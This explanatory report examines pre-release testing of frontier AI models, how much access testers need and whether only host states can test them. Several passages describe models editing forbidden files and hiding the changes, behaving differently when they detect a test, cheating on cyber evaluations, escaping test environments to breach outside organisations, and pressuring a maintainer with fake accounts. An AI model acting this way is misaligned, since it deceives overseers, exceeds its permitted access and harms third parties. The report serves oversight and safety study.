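# Pre-release testing of frontier AI models and the advantage of the states that host their developers

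## What pre-release testing is and who does it

Pre-release testing is the examination of an AI model before its developer offers it to the public or to customers. Testers try to find out what the model can do (for example, break into a company's network or help someone build a biological weapon), how it behaves when it works for hours with little supervision, and how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. The companies that build the models do most of this testing. Private groups do some of it, as do offices that a few governments have set up since 2023.

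Governments worry most about the models of frontier developers, the handful of companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on AI risks written with guidance from over 100 independent experts, defines general-purpose models and systems as those that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The same model that drafts letters can also look for security flaws in a bank's software, and its developer may not know how good it is at finding them until somebody tests it.

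### Weights and inference compute

A trained model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights. During training, the developer passes text and other data through a network of simple calculations on thousands of specialised chips, and a program adjusts the weights a little after each batch to improve the outputs. The weights are enormously expensive to produce but cheap to copy. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model, or retrain it so that it no longer refuses anything, which is a good part of why developers guard them so closely.

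Running a finished model also takes computing power, called inference compute. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and every token requires some calculation. A tester's token budget therefore affects the results of a test as well as its cost. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a test in which a model from the American developer Anthropic attacked a simulated corporate network. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human about 20 hours. The institute allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Claude Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and its results were still improving when it reached the token limit. A tester with a tenth of that budget would have underestimated the model.

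Products with the same weights can also behave differently. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its June models (a system card is the testing report a developer publishes with a model) describes two products with identical weights. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has classifiers, which are filters that detect requests in risky areas such as cybersecurity and biology. In Anthropic's own apps, a request that triggers them goes to an older model instead. Claude Mythos 5 runs without the relevant filters and is available only to vetted partners. When Anthropic ran a benchmark of attacks on the engine that executes code in the Chrome browser, Fable 5's filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts. Someone who tested only the public version would have learned a fair amount about the filters but almost nothing about what the weights can do. A serious test programme therefore needs the model with and without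 its safeguards, and only the developer can supply the version without them.

### One model from training to release

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic documented in unusual detail in its system card, shows the order in which things happen.

Testing began before training had finished. Anthropic saved snapshots of the model at various points and kept a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. It also ran an automated review of several hundred thousand records of the model's behaviour during training. The review found that in about 0.01% of training episodes, the model had got around network restrictions and downloaded data that let it take a shortcut through its task. Normally, only the developer tests the model at this stage. An outsider could take part only if the developer shared an unfinished snapshot or its training records.

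Anthropic next had to decide when to let its own staff use the model. Developers call this internal deployment, and it means using a model for the company's own code and research, often well before release. Anthropic had allowed it for earlier models as soon as a snapshot looked ready on the tests run during training. Mythos Preview looked capable enough to do damage inside the company's systems, so for the first time Anthropic held the model back for 24 hours. A small group ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel, including attempts to get the model to steal its own weights. The model refused, the group found no evidence of coherent hostile goals, and the first version went into internal use on 24 February 2026.

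Over the following weeks, Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents. For instance, an early version of the model found a way to edit files it had no permission to touch, then took steps to keep the edits out of the change history. Anthropic conceded that the 24-hour review had missed the most concerning behaviours, which came to light only through monitored internal use. Some of what a developer knows about a new model therefore comes from hundreds of employees giving it real work, and an outside tester with a list of prepared tasks probably could not reproduce that.

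Outsiders also see little of this phase. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes external oversight of it as limited and proposes that developers report on the capabilities, uses, safety measures and governance of the models they run in-house. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the phase matters even to people who care only about released products, because companies use their best internal models to build the next ones. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* estimates that the phase lasts months for the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Mythos Preview was used internally for six weeks before its public announcement on 7 April.

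Before that announcement, Anthropic gave the model to external groups, including government organisations, to test for risks from cyber attack, weapons-related knowledge, manipulation and loss of control. The private groups it named include METR, Epoch AI and Andon Labs. The AI Security Institute has since confirmed that it tested a pre-release snapshot for any tendency to sabotage AI safety research. In another outside test, the model had to rediscover the five key insights of an unpublished piece of machine-learning research. It found four, compared with two for its predecessor, and Anthropic called the result a lower bound because the testers had so little time.

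Anthropic then released Mythos Preview, but only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. These partners could run their own tests on the version they received. Everyone else, including most of the world's governments, still could not test the model.

### Who does the testing

The developer does most pre-release testing. Anthropic ran the majority of evaluations for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in-house. No other tester has comparable access to every snapshot, the training records, the model's internal activity and the engineers who can explain an odd result. But the developer also has a commercial interest in the model it is testing. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said that developers' safety work followed no common standard and that nobody outside the companies could verify the results. Acting in good faith does not entirely solve these problems.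 In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic reported oversights, discovered late in the process, that had put it at risk of underestimating the model, and admitted that its verdicts increasingly relied on subjective judgement.

Private evaluators range from non-profit research groups such as METR to security firms that developers hire for a particular job. They work on the developer's terms and sometimes don't test the model itself. Most of the smaller firms that tested Fable 5's cyber safeguards in 2026 did so by attacking an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, fitted with very similar safeguards. One of them, 10a Labs, spent about 20 hours on this. Such work can find weaknesses, but it is weak evidence that a model is safe. Anthropic also attached caveats to the bug bounty it ran at the same time, in which participants could not automate their attacks.

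Unlike most private evaluators, a government institute has no commercial stake in the results and can use classified information. The UK government argued in 2023 that only governments can test for dangers to national security, since such tests require very sensitive knowledge. A developer can hire a retired weapons scientist, but it cannot easily build a test from classified material. Three government institutes matter most for what follows, and they differ more than their names suggest.

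The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It says it has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and access to leading models before deployment. It is not a regulator and takes no responsibility for any developer's decision to release a model.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the US Commerce Department's standards agency, and tests models under agreements with their developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models that were still unreleased, and that developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none.

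The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It has more than 125 staff (European Commission, *European AI Office*). Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to request access to a model for evaluation, fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, and request that the developer withdraw a model from the market (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*).

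### The claim, and the three questions inside it

On one view, only states that host a developer's training infrastructure and research teams can conduct internal pre-release testing. If so, a government without a frontier developer in its country has to trust what host governments tell it.

There are good reasons for this view. The weights, the computers and the people who understand the model are usually inside one company, and the case of Mythos Preview suggests that some of the worst behaviour shows up only there. The case for it may also be getting stronger. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think-tank RUSI, predicts that outside evaluators will need more access as models grow more sophisticated. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes a deepest level of access that goes beyond current practice. Testing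 at that level would probably give the most accurate outside results, but would likely take more than 20 business days. As testers need deeper access to a company's systems and staff, it ought to matter more which state's territory they are on.

The terms "internal" and "hosting" are both ambiguous. Strictly, internal testing means testing within the developer's own systems, with its staff and tools. People also use the phrase loosely for any testing before release, which a government might well be able to do without testing inside the developer's systems. "Hosting" is ambiguous because a company's headquarters, research teams and training data centres can be in different countries. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and an American parent. Anthropic is a San Francisco company that provides its models in the European Economic Area through a legal entity, Anthropic Ireland, Limited,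 but that does not make Ireland the host of its research.

The bigger trouble is the word "can", which runs together three questions.

1. Who can physically run the test? This is about a working connection to the model (or a copy of it), enough inference compute, and people who know what to look for.
2. Who can permit or forbid it? Here what counts is control over the model and legal authority over whoever has that control.
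3. Who can compel it? A government that wants to test a model against the developer's wishes needs a law that covers the case and some way of making a refusal hurt.

The organizations able to test a model well may not be the ones with access to it. A laboratory with excellent testers may be refused access, and a regulator with the right to demand a model may have no staff who can examine it properly.

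On 16 June 2026, a British minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been among the few bodies allowed to examine Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the official record of the debate. Anthropic confirms that it gave AISI early checkpoints (snapshots from before the final version) of Mythos 5 and the launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. AISI had this access although Britain does not host Anthropic's headquarters or, as far as is known, its training.

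The loose version of the claim is false, because a state that does not host the developer tested the developer's most capable models before release. The case does not refute the strict version, because AISI examined only what Anthropic chose to open to it, which is much less than observing the model at work among the company's own engineers. The case also provides no evidence that Britain could have insisted on access. When Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September, Anthropic had declined to submit it to AISI while giving similar American organisations access, according to a Financial Times report relayed in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Nothing in the ITPro article suggests that AISI had lost the staff or computers to run a test since June.

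## What a test needs: model access, computing power and the developer's staff

A government with permission to test a model still depends on the developer at almost every step. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, describes fairly fully how one government institute works. AISI's tests have since become longer and more demanding, but its later reports suggest that the order of work is much the same.

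### From scope to report

The institute and the developer first agree on which risks to test for, which version of the model to test, and when to finish. In 2024, AISI's priorities included dangerous capabilities, safeguards and effects on society. The developer has to tell the institute in advance that a model is coming and when it is due for release, so that the institute can plan. AISI also wanted developers to guarantee that they would not log its prompts, since anyone with the test questions can train a model on the answers.

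Next, the developer provides the model. AISI asked for the version that the public will get and a helpful-only version. It also wanted to switch safeguards on and off and to train the model further. The developer may change the model during testing. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates for one outside test of a model from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. The biosecurity group got access on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings on 30 October. On 6 November, OpenAI sent updated versions that were candidates for launch. SecureBio submitted its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

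Before the model arrives, AISI builds most of its tasks, writes down the methods and scoring rules, and drafts the report. It has the methods, rules and draft reviewed then too, because there is little time for this work once testing starts. The developer contributes almost nothing to these preparations, but it matters a great deal for elicitation, which is getting a model to perform as well as it can. Testers adjust prompts and settings and build scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools such as a command line and feeds the results back to it. They can't finish this until they have the model, and the developer's engineers usually already know which techniques work. AISI keeps the tasks it uses for tuning separate from the tasks it scores, so that it doesn't overestimate the model.

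Testers have to run each task many times, because language models generate text partly at random and can fail a task on one attempt and pass it on another. Even ten failures in ten attempts are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true success rate of about 26%, which would be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. AISI's 2024 plan started with automated tests, which took a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If these found something worrying, specialists would spend another week or two on prompts and attacks made for that model. The most serious cases called for full expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to draw out harmful help, and sometimes for studies of whether people do better with the model than with an internet search. Those could take several weeks. Throughout testing, the developer has to keep an unreleased model running at high volume,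 and often does so for less time than the testers would like.

Every run leaves a transcript, a log of what the model was told, wrote and did. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* warns that a pass rate alone does not show whether more engineering effort would have solved more tasks. A model can also pass by cheating, and in July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model might fail because it refused the task or because a tool broke. To tell these cases apart, testers need the model's full written reasoning from the developer, because a summary may leave out relevant details.

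Finally, the institute reports to the developer, ideally before release, while there is still time to make changes. At this stage the developer has to supply someone with the authority to act on bad news. The public usually hears later. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), AISI tested the model from 10 to 13 November 2026 and published its findings on 1 December, two weeks after the launch.

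### What each level of access adds

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* sorts access to a model into three bands. With black-box access, a tester sends inputs and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's workings and some ability to train it. White-box access lets the tester see and alter all of the model's internal activity. This section divides access into smaller steps because these bands are rather broad. For example, access to a version without safeguards counts as black-box, although the lack of safeguards greatly affects what a tester can learn.

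A tester who can only prompt the release version can find out whether it will help someone who asks for something dangerous. But when it gives no help, the tester can't tell whether it was unable to or refused. Without any pre-release access, nobody outside the company can check whether the model will help with such requests until the public has it.

Testing a helpful-only version with the filters also disabled shows whether the model could have helped with a harmful request, and can show which safeguard is blocking such requests. SecureBio tested several configurations of GPT-6.2 Astra with the same weights. The versions with full production safeguards refused every request on its benchmark for evading biosecurity screening. When OpenAI turned off the external filters, an early version of the model rarely refused. The filters had hidden this weakness, so SecureBio could not have found it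 in the finished product. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request on that task without the filters. The case is strong evidence for deeper access, because an outside group found a weakness before release and got it fixed.

Current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reading these steps can show whether a model failed because it lacked the knowledge or because it underperformed deliberately after identifying a possible test. The final answer can be identical in both cases. However, the chain of thought may leave out some of what influenced the answer.

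**Fine-tuning** is further training on examples the tester chooses. It can show whether an ability that looks absent is only suppressed, and how little effort it would take to restore it. A tester doesn't need the weights for this, since the developer can run the training on its own machines and give the tester access to the resulting model. The paper puts fine-tuning on the tester's own data in the grey-box band, along with log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible next token. Log-probabilities help testers measure rare behaviour. If a model gives a particular harmful answer once in 100,000 tries, a tester who samples 1,000 answers has about a 99% chance of never seeing it. With log-probabilities, the tester can calculate the likelihood of that answer directly.

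**Inspection of internal activity.** As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train simple detectors, called probes, to find activation patterns that go with a particular idea, such as "this is a test". Testers can then check whether a model registers something that it never writes down. A tester who can alter activations can also suppress the pattern and see whether the model's behaviour changes. White-box access, as the paper defines it, also includes gradients, which measure how a small change to an input or a weight would change the output. Attackers, and testers imitating them, use gradients to search for weaknesses far more efficiently than by trying prompts.

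A tester has custody of the weights when it holds a copy of them on its own computers. The paper's list of white-box methods doesn't include custody, which adds little to what a tester can measure but reduces how much it has to take on trust. Only a tester with its own copy can check whether its results hold when the developer can't see or log the tests or alter the model between runs. It can also repeat a test two years later, after the developer has withdrawn the model, or try a method that the developer's interface doesn't support.

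Most tests need only a remote connection, provided the developer offers the right kind. Tests of capability, safeguards and long autonomous tasks work by sending text back and forth. Fine-tuning also works remotely, and inspecting activations can too, at least in principle. According to the paper, developers could offer that inspection through an interface while keeping the weights on their own servers. I would reserve custody of the weights for tests on secret material that the developer must not see, independent checks on the developer's interface, and long-term replication. Deeper access makes the model easier to steal, which is a large part of why developers limit it.

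### How strong the case for white-box access is

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) makes the most developed recent case for going beyond black-box tests. Apollo, which specialises in detecting deception by AI models, had already helped with a 2024 paper, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Its newer argument rests on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use and behave differently. If a model behaves well because the situation looks like a test, good results are weak evidence of how it will behave in real use. Apollo thinks that governments and outside evaluators may soon be unable to check safety claims about loss of control without access to the models' internal workings.

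The suspicion is plausible. In April 2026, AISI described an experiment in which it placed an open-source agent in a sealed test environment. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its human operators.

Apollo's best evidence comes from a joint project with OpenAI on the model o3. The researchers edited the model's written reasoning and counted how often it took covert actions. When they removed passages in which o3 speculated about a test, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages in a separate comparison, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Because the researchers made these edits themselves, the differences are hard to attribute to coincidence. But o3 is now an old model. The researchers also needed to read and edit its reasoning text, which requires more than ordinary black-box access but much less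 than access to activations.

For activations, Apollo relies on Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic found signs of evaluation awareness in the model's internal activity at a rate of 6.5%, against 0.8% in what the model wrote. A tester who only read the reasoning would have missed most of it. But detecting the idea of a test with a probe doesn't show that the idea changed the model's behavior. To find out whether it did, Anthropic suppressed the relevant patterns. Apollo reports "some increase in certain forms of misaligned behavior" but gives no figure. Suppressing a pattern may also disturb other things in the model, so even a clear increase would need careful interpretation.

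This is good evidence that black-box tests of deception can be too reassuring. It is weaker evidence that outside testers with white-box access would find things the developer had missed, because the developer did the internal inspection itself. In January 2026, *Expanding External Access* reported no known case of an outside evaluator piloting white-box access on a closed model. Apollo also has an interest here, since this kind of testing is its business. Its request for parity still seems reasonable. If a developer's own testers used a method, outside testers should get an equivalent unless the developer can show that they don't need it.

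Evaluation awareness is mainly a problem for reassuring results, where a model failed to do something dangerous or chose not to. A model that breaks into a simulated network has demonstrated the ability to do so, whether or not it detected that the network was simulated.

### What a small computing budget hides

A model can also appear safe because the tester couldn't afford enough computing power to show what it can do. In *More compute, more capability* (July 2026), AISI varied the number of tokens a model could use on each task. Models solved around 8% of the tasks in its narrow cyber suite only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some tasks took up to 50 million. AISI and the security company Irregular had reported a similar pattern in March, in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*.

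The token budget has a large effect on headline figures. AISI estimates a model's time horizon, which here means the length of task the model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. For the strongest models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. A minister would probably draw quite different conclusions about the danger from these two numbers, even though the models were the same.

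AISI estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's task, and billions on a week's. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest and hardest tasks first. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a cap that was harmless last year can give misleading results this year. AISI found that the trend in cyber time horizons over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher token budget.

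More computing power doesn't improve results on every test. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical questions, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. The gains seem largest where a model can check its own work, such as by running code or trying an attack. It makes sense to raise the budget until the results stop improving, and to state in the report if they never stopped.

### A worked example: the Zero Energy network

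AISI spent five months designing, building and securing its hardest cyber test so far. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes the test, a simulated company network with stronger security than the one Mythos Preview had attacked in April and no deliberately planted way in. The American security company SpecterOps helped build the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design.

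*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the network of a fictional company doing sensitive research. The network had separate corporate, management and research sections, each with its own system of accounts. The model started on a machine with network access but no login details. AISI told it to recover the scrambled password of the chief administrator account in the research section, and gave it no hints about how to do so.

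GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 that finished, and an infrastructure fault ended the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports AISI's caution that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulated networks.

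Several conditions made the attack easier than a real one. OpenAI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the results don't describe the public product. The network's machines had automated protection, but no human or AI defenders were watching for an intruder. A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off for technical reasons. AISI had also misconfigured a router, which let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network. But AISI thinks that better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could improve on these results, and calls them "a floor, not a ceiling". The test is strong evidence that the models can find and carry out a new attack on a well-built network, but it provides very little evidence about whether defenders would catch and stop them.

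AISI needed OpenAI to provide a connection to the unreleased model with its safeguards off and a lot of tokens, but the test design didn't require a copy of the weights. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, took 15.4 hours and cost $168. In earlier research, AISI had capped its narrow cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens, which would have stopped a run of that length about 3% of the way through.

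At a median of $168 a run, a government would spend $168,000 to test a model on 100 tasks of this size, with ten attempts at each. This treats the median as the average, and a few very long runs could raise the total. At GPT-6 Astra's median of $429, the same programme would cost $429,000. Tasks that would take a human a week could cost much more. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run costs about $2.30 per million tokens, so at that rate a run of a billion tokens would cost around $2,300, and a thousand such runs $2.3 million.

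Prices also vary widely between models. According to AISI figures in The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, a 100-million-token run on an earlier simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download.

Most governments can afford even the larger sums, and $168,000 is a small part of AISI's £66 million a year. Time on the developer's machines is harder to get. The thousand runs would take 15,400 hours one after another, or a little over six days with 100 running at once. A tester can buy that capacity for a released model, but the developer decides how much to make available for an unreleased one. A national computing centre won't help, however much a government spends on it, unless it holds the model's weights.

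### What the developer's staff know

Some of the most useful information about a model has to come from its developer. *Expanding External Access* lists four kinds that a developer could share: what went into the training data, how the company will set up the finished product, the results of internal tests, and how the safeguards work. Each can change how an outside test result should be interpreted. If the training data included something very close to a test task, a high score may reflect memory more than skill. If a hidden instruction made the model avoid a subject, its failure to answer doesn't show whether it could have answered without that instruction.

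Developers publish much of this information. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has chapters on training, internal deployment, dangerous capabilities, safeguards and the threats the company considered. Developers sometimes give outside testers more. OpenAI and Anthropic have given AISI and CAISI details of how their safeguards were built, along with known vulnerabilities, to help them look for further weaknesses.

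Documents are of limited use, however, because the developer chooses what to include and may leave out details that would help an attacker or a competitor. *Expanding External Access* reports that in one case OpenAI gave METR an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This was better than nothing, but METR could not see the internal results for itself. As of January 2026, no frontier developer appeared to have shared more than fairly general information about its training data.

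Testers also run into questions that nobody anticipated when writing the documentation. If an agent gets stuck in the same odd way in eight runs out of ten, the tester needs to know whether earlier versions did this too, whether someone changed the training to fix it, and whether a different tool would get round it. An engineer who has worked with the model for months may be able to answer in five minutes. AISI therefore asked for regular technical discussions, before and during testing, with the people most experienced in evaluating the model. These can happen by video, so the engineers' location matters less than whether their employer lets them take part.

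An outside group can gain some of this knowledge by testing successive models. SecureBio recognised the missing refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra as a change because it had tested earlier pre-release models, including GPT-6 Astra, in a similar configuration. A government testing its first frontier model would have no such comparison and would have to ask OpenAI whether the behaviour was new.

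## Why weights stay with the developer, and what hosting adds

A government with its own copy of a model's weights would depend much less on the developer. But developers of closed models (those whose weights the public can't download) rarely agree to provide a copy, and they are reluctant to make even the smaller concession of white-box access.

### Why developers refuse

Developers keep the weights mainly because theft is permanent. A developer can cancel a careless tester's remote login, but it can't recall a copied file. In February 2023, Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved outside researchers, and the full weights ended up on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the think tank RUSI, attributes the leak to human and technical errors and inadequate protection.

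Losing a model's weights becomes less serious as other models catch up. In mid-2026, AISI found that two open-weight models did about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them, so a thief who stole a two-year-old model would probably gain little. But pre-release testing happens when the weights are newest and most valuable.

Every extra copy also means more people and machines to protect. Suppose, for illustration, that any site holding the weights has a 2% chance of losing them in a given year. If a developer with one site gives copies to nine testers whose security is just as good, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one site loses the weights that year rises from 2% to about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰).

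Some sites will be weaker than others. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study from the American research organisation RAND, provides the usual yardstick. It defines five security levels by the attackers a site could probably stop. Level 1 is enough against amateurs, and level 2 against professional hackers who make a moderate effort. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. Level 4 is for routine operations by the most capable state agencies, and level 5 is for their top-priority operations. A developer that has reached level 3 loses much of the benefit if a tester keeps a second copy of the weights at level 2. This argument doesn't always favour the developer, because an intelligence service's secure site may well be harder to break into than a technology company.

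Weights are also of little use without software to run them, which developers keep secret too. A frontier model is too big for one chip, so the software has to divide the network among many chips, pass intermediate results between them and handle many requests at once. It reveals a good deal about how the model is built and what it costs to run, which competitors would like to know. In 2025, US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing information about the hardware and software behind the company's AI supercomputers. If a developer handed over the weights without this software, the tester would have to write its own and might get worse results from the same model.

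Hurel and colleagues summarize these worries in a matrix of access types and risk types. "High" means that an attack would be much harder without that access, "medium" means that the access helps substantially, and "low" means that it helps only a little or indirectly. The table shows part of the matrix.

| What the tester can reach | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Accidental exposure | Stolen login details | Access that outlasts permission |
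|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Medium | – | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Model internals, read only | High | – | High | Medium | – |
| Model internals, with power to change them | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| The computers that run the model | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | High |

The researchers consider the ability to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access overall. They also warn that access to the computers that run a model is the hardest kind to detect and revoke. But they rate even ordinary prompting a "medium" risk for theft, because an attacker can collect a model's answers in bulk and train an imitation on them. A developer that keeps its weights therefore still runs some risk of having its model's capabilities copied.

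These ratings are judgements based on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, rather than measurements. The researchers call them indicative and concede that some of the threats are hypothetical. Google paid for the project. The matrix covers evaluation companies and independent researchers but not government regulators. A state laboratory with vetted staff and a guarded building is a different sort of recipient, so the matrix is better evidence of what worries developers than of what would happen if a body such as AISI held a copy of the weights.

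### How large the weights are

The physical job of moving a model is easy. Most frontier developers don't publish the size of their models, but the Chinese company Moonshot AI does. Its Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights, according to Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*. At one byte per parameter, the sum is short:

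- 2.8 trillion bytes is 2.8 terabytes, or 22.4 trillion bits.
- A 10-gigabit line carries 10 billion bits a second, so the transfer takes 2,240 seconds, or about 37 minutes.

Some developers store each parameter in two bytes, which doubles the time, and others in half a byte, which halves it. Either way, the file fits on one or two storage drives small enough to carry out of the building in a coat pocket.

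Running the model is harder, because it takes accelerators, the specialised chips that do the calculations, with enough combined memory to hold all the weights. The widely used Nvidia H200 has 141 gigabytes, so at one byte per parameter the weights of Kimi K3 alone would fill 20 of them. Servers usually hold eight chips each, which makes three servers with 24 chips a practical minimum. A test programme with many runs at once needs far more, because each run takes up additional memory. A cluster of 64 chips would have about 9 terabytes, of which roughly 6 would be left for the runs. At an assumed $30,000 each, the chips would cost $1.9 million, not including the servers, the network or the electricity.

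A rich country can afford that, although it may struggle to find engineers who can make 64 chips work as one machine. A poorer country may be unable to do either. The main obstacle to giving a government its own copy is therefore security, followed by hardware, while transmitting the weights is hardly an obstacle.

Remote testing suits developers because a company that fears theft can slow the connection out of its data centre with little effect on testers. At 10 megabits a second, a thief would need 26 days to copy Kimi K3. A test sends only text, which takes far less time. AISI allowed 100 million tokens for each attack on its simulated corporate network, or about 400 megabytes at four characters per token. The same connection would carry that in a little over five minutes.

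### The incidents of July 2026

A developer can keep its weights secure and still fail to control what the model does. In mid-July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download, reported a security breach. *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that OpenAI said on 21 July that its own unreleased models had caused the breach while it was testing their cyber capabilities. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the models were running with reduced safeguards, in an environment OpenAI believed to be isolated, and that they reached the systems Hugging Face uses to serve its customers.

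The company's later investigation found that the models had also entered other organisations' systems, including those of a customer of the cloud-computing company Modal Labs. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and OpenAI's on-call staff traced it to the models but decided that the evaluation could continue.

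OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) sets out the company's findings and its plans for better security, monitoring and alignment (getting models to act as their developers intend). OpenAI (2026) says that the security company CrowdStrike helped it check what the models had done, and that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, assessed the models' behaviour. But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page analysis therefore starts ten days after the alert, so outsiders have to rely mainly on OpenAI to learn why the staff let the test go on.

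Anthropic, like OpenAI, ran into trouble. In late July, it announced that Claude had left its test environments and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks*.

Outside testers had incidents in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber challenge that the institute ran 122 times across several models. In 10 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. In the worst case, as AISI (2026) later explained, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI found no real-world harm. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that the institute did not count this as an escape because it had deliberately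 given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. On 29 July, the day after AISI discovered its incident, the private evaluator Irregular had an incident while testing OpenAI models, according to CyberScoop.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and made three changes before resuming them, according to its report *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October. It tightened control over agents' internet access, began monitoring evaluations in real time, and reconsidered how it designs its tests and the environments they run in. The National Cyber Security Centre supported the work. AISI could then restart most of its evaluations, but it called this only a first phase. It also used simulations to study some of the behaviour more safely. In September, it reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised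 attacks on the software supply chain in these simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

### Whether the incidents favour testing inside the developer

These events could support a reasonable case for keeping tests inside the developer. Each outside test site adds a place where a model with its safeguards off can do damage, much as each copy of the weights adds something to steal. AISI is among the best-staffed government testers, and it still had to stop its own agents after they acted against real people. A less experienced institute would probably do worse. The developer also knows its model best and can take it offline at once.

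But OpenAI and Anthropic had all of those advantages, and their models still got out. Most of a month passed between the alert and OpenAI's public statement, while AISI stopped its tests and contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it. The comparison is somewhat generous to AISI, since the agents had already done their work by the time its monitoring detected them, and two cases are a small sample. Even so, the record does not support the idea that a model is safe to test as long as it stays with the company that built it.

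Woodward and Rogoyski blame people more than models, and object to press reports that OpenAI's models had "gone rogue". In their view, the models looked for complex routes through a computer system because OpenAI had told them to, and OpenAI had failed to enforce any limits. They conclude that any organisation can practise containment on its own computers, without owning a frontier model. This is encouraging for outside governments, but their account may understate the models' part in such incidents. AISI concluded that alignment failures had contributed to its own incident, and OpenAI's account also discusses misalignment. AISI's practical advice is still similar, because it holds that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

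On balance, the incidents are stronger evidence against trusting developers' containment than for keeping tests inside developers' systems. Moving every test there would have prevented the incidents at AISI and Irregular. It would not have prevented those at OpenAI and Anthropic, and it would have left fewer outsiders able to judge whether the companies' repairs had worked. The incidents do support requiring a government that asks for a model without safeguards to show first that it can contain one. The Australian government has since published guidance on the subject, titled *Securing AI testing environments*.

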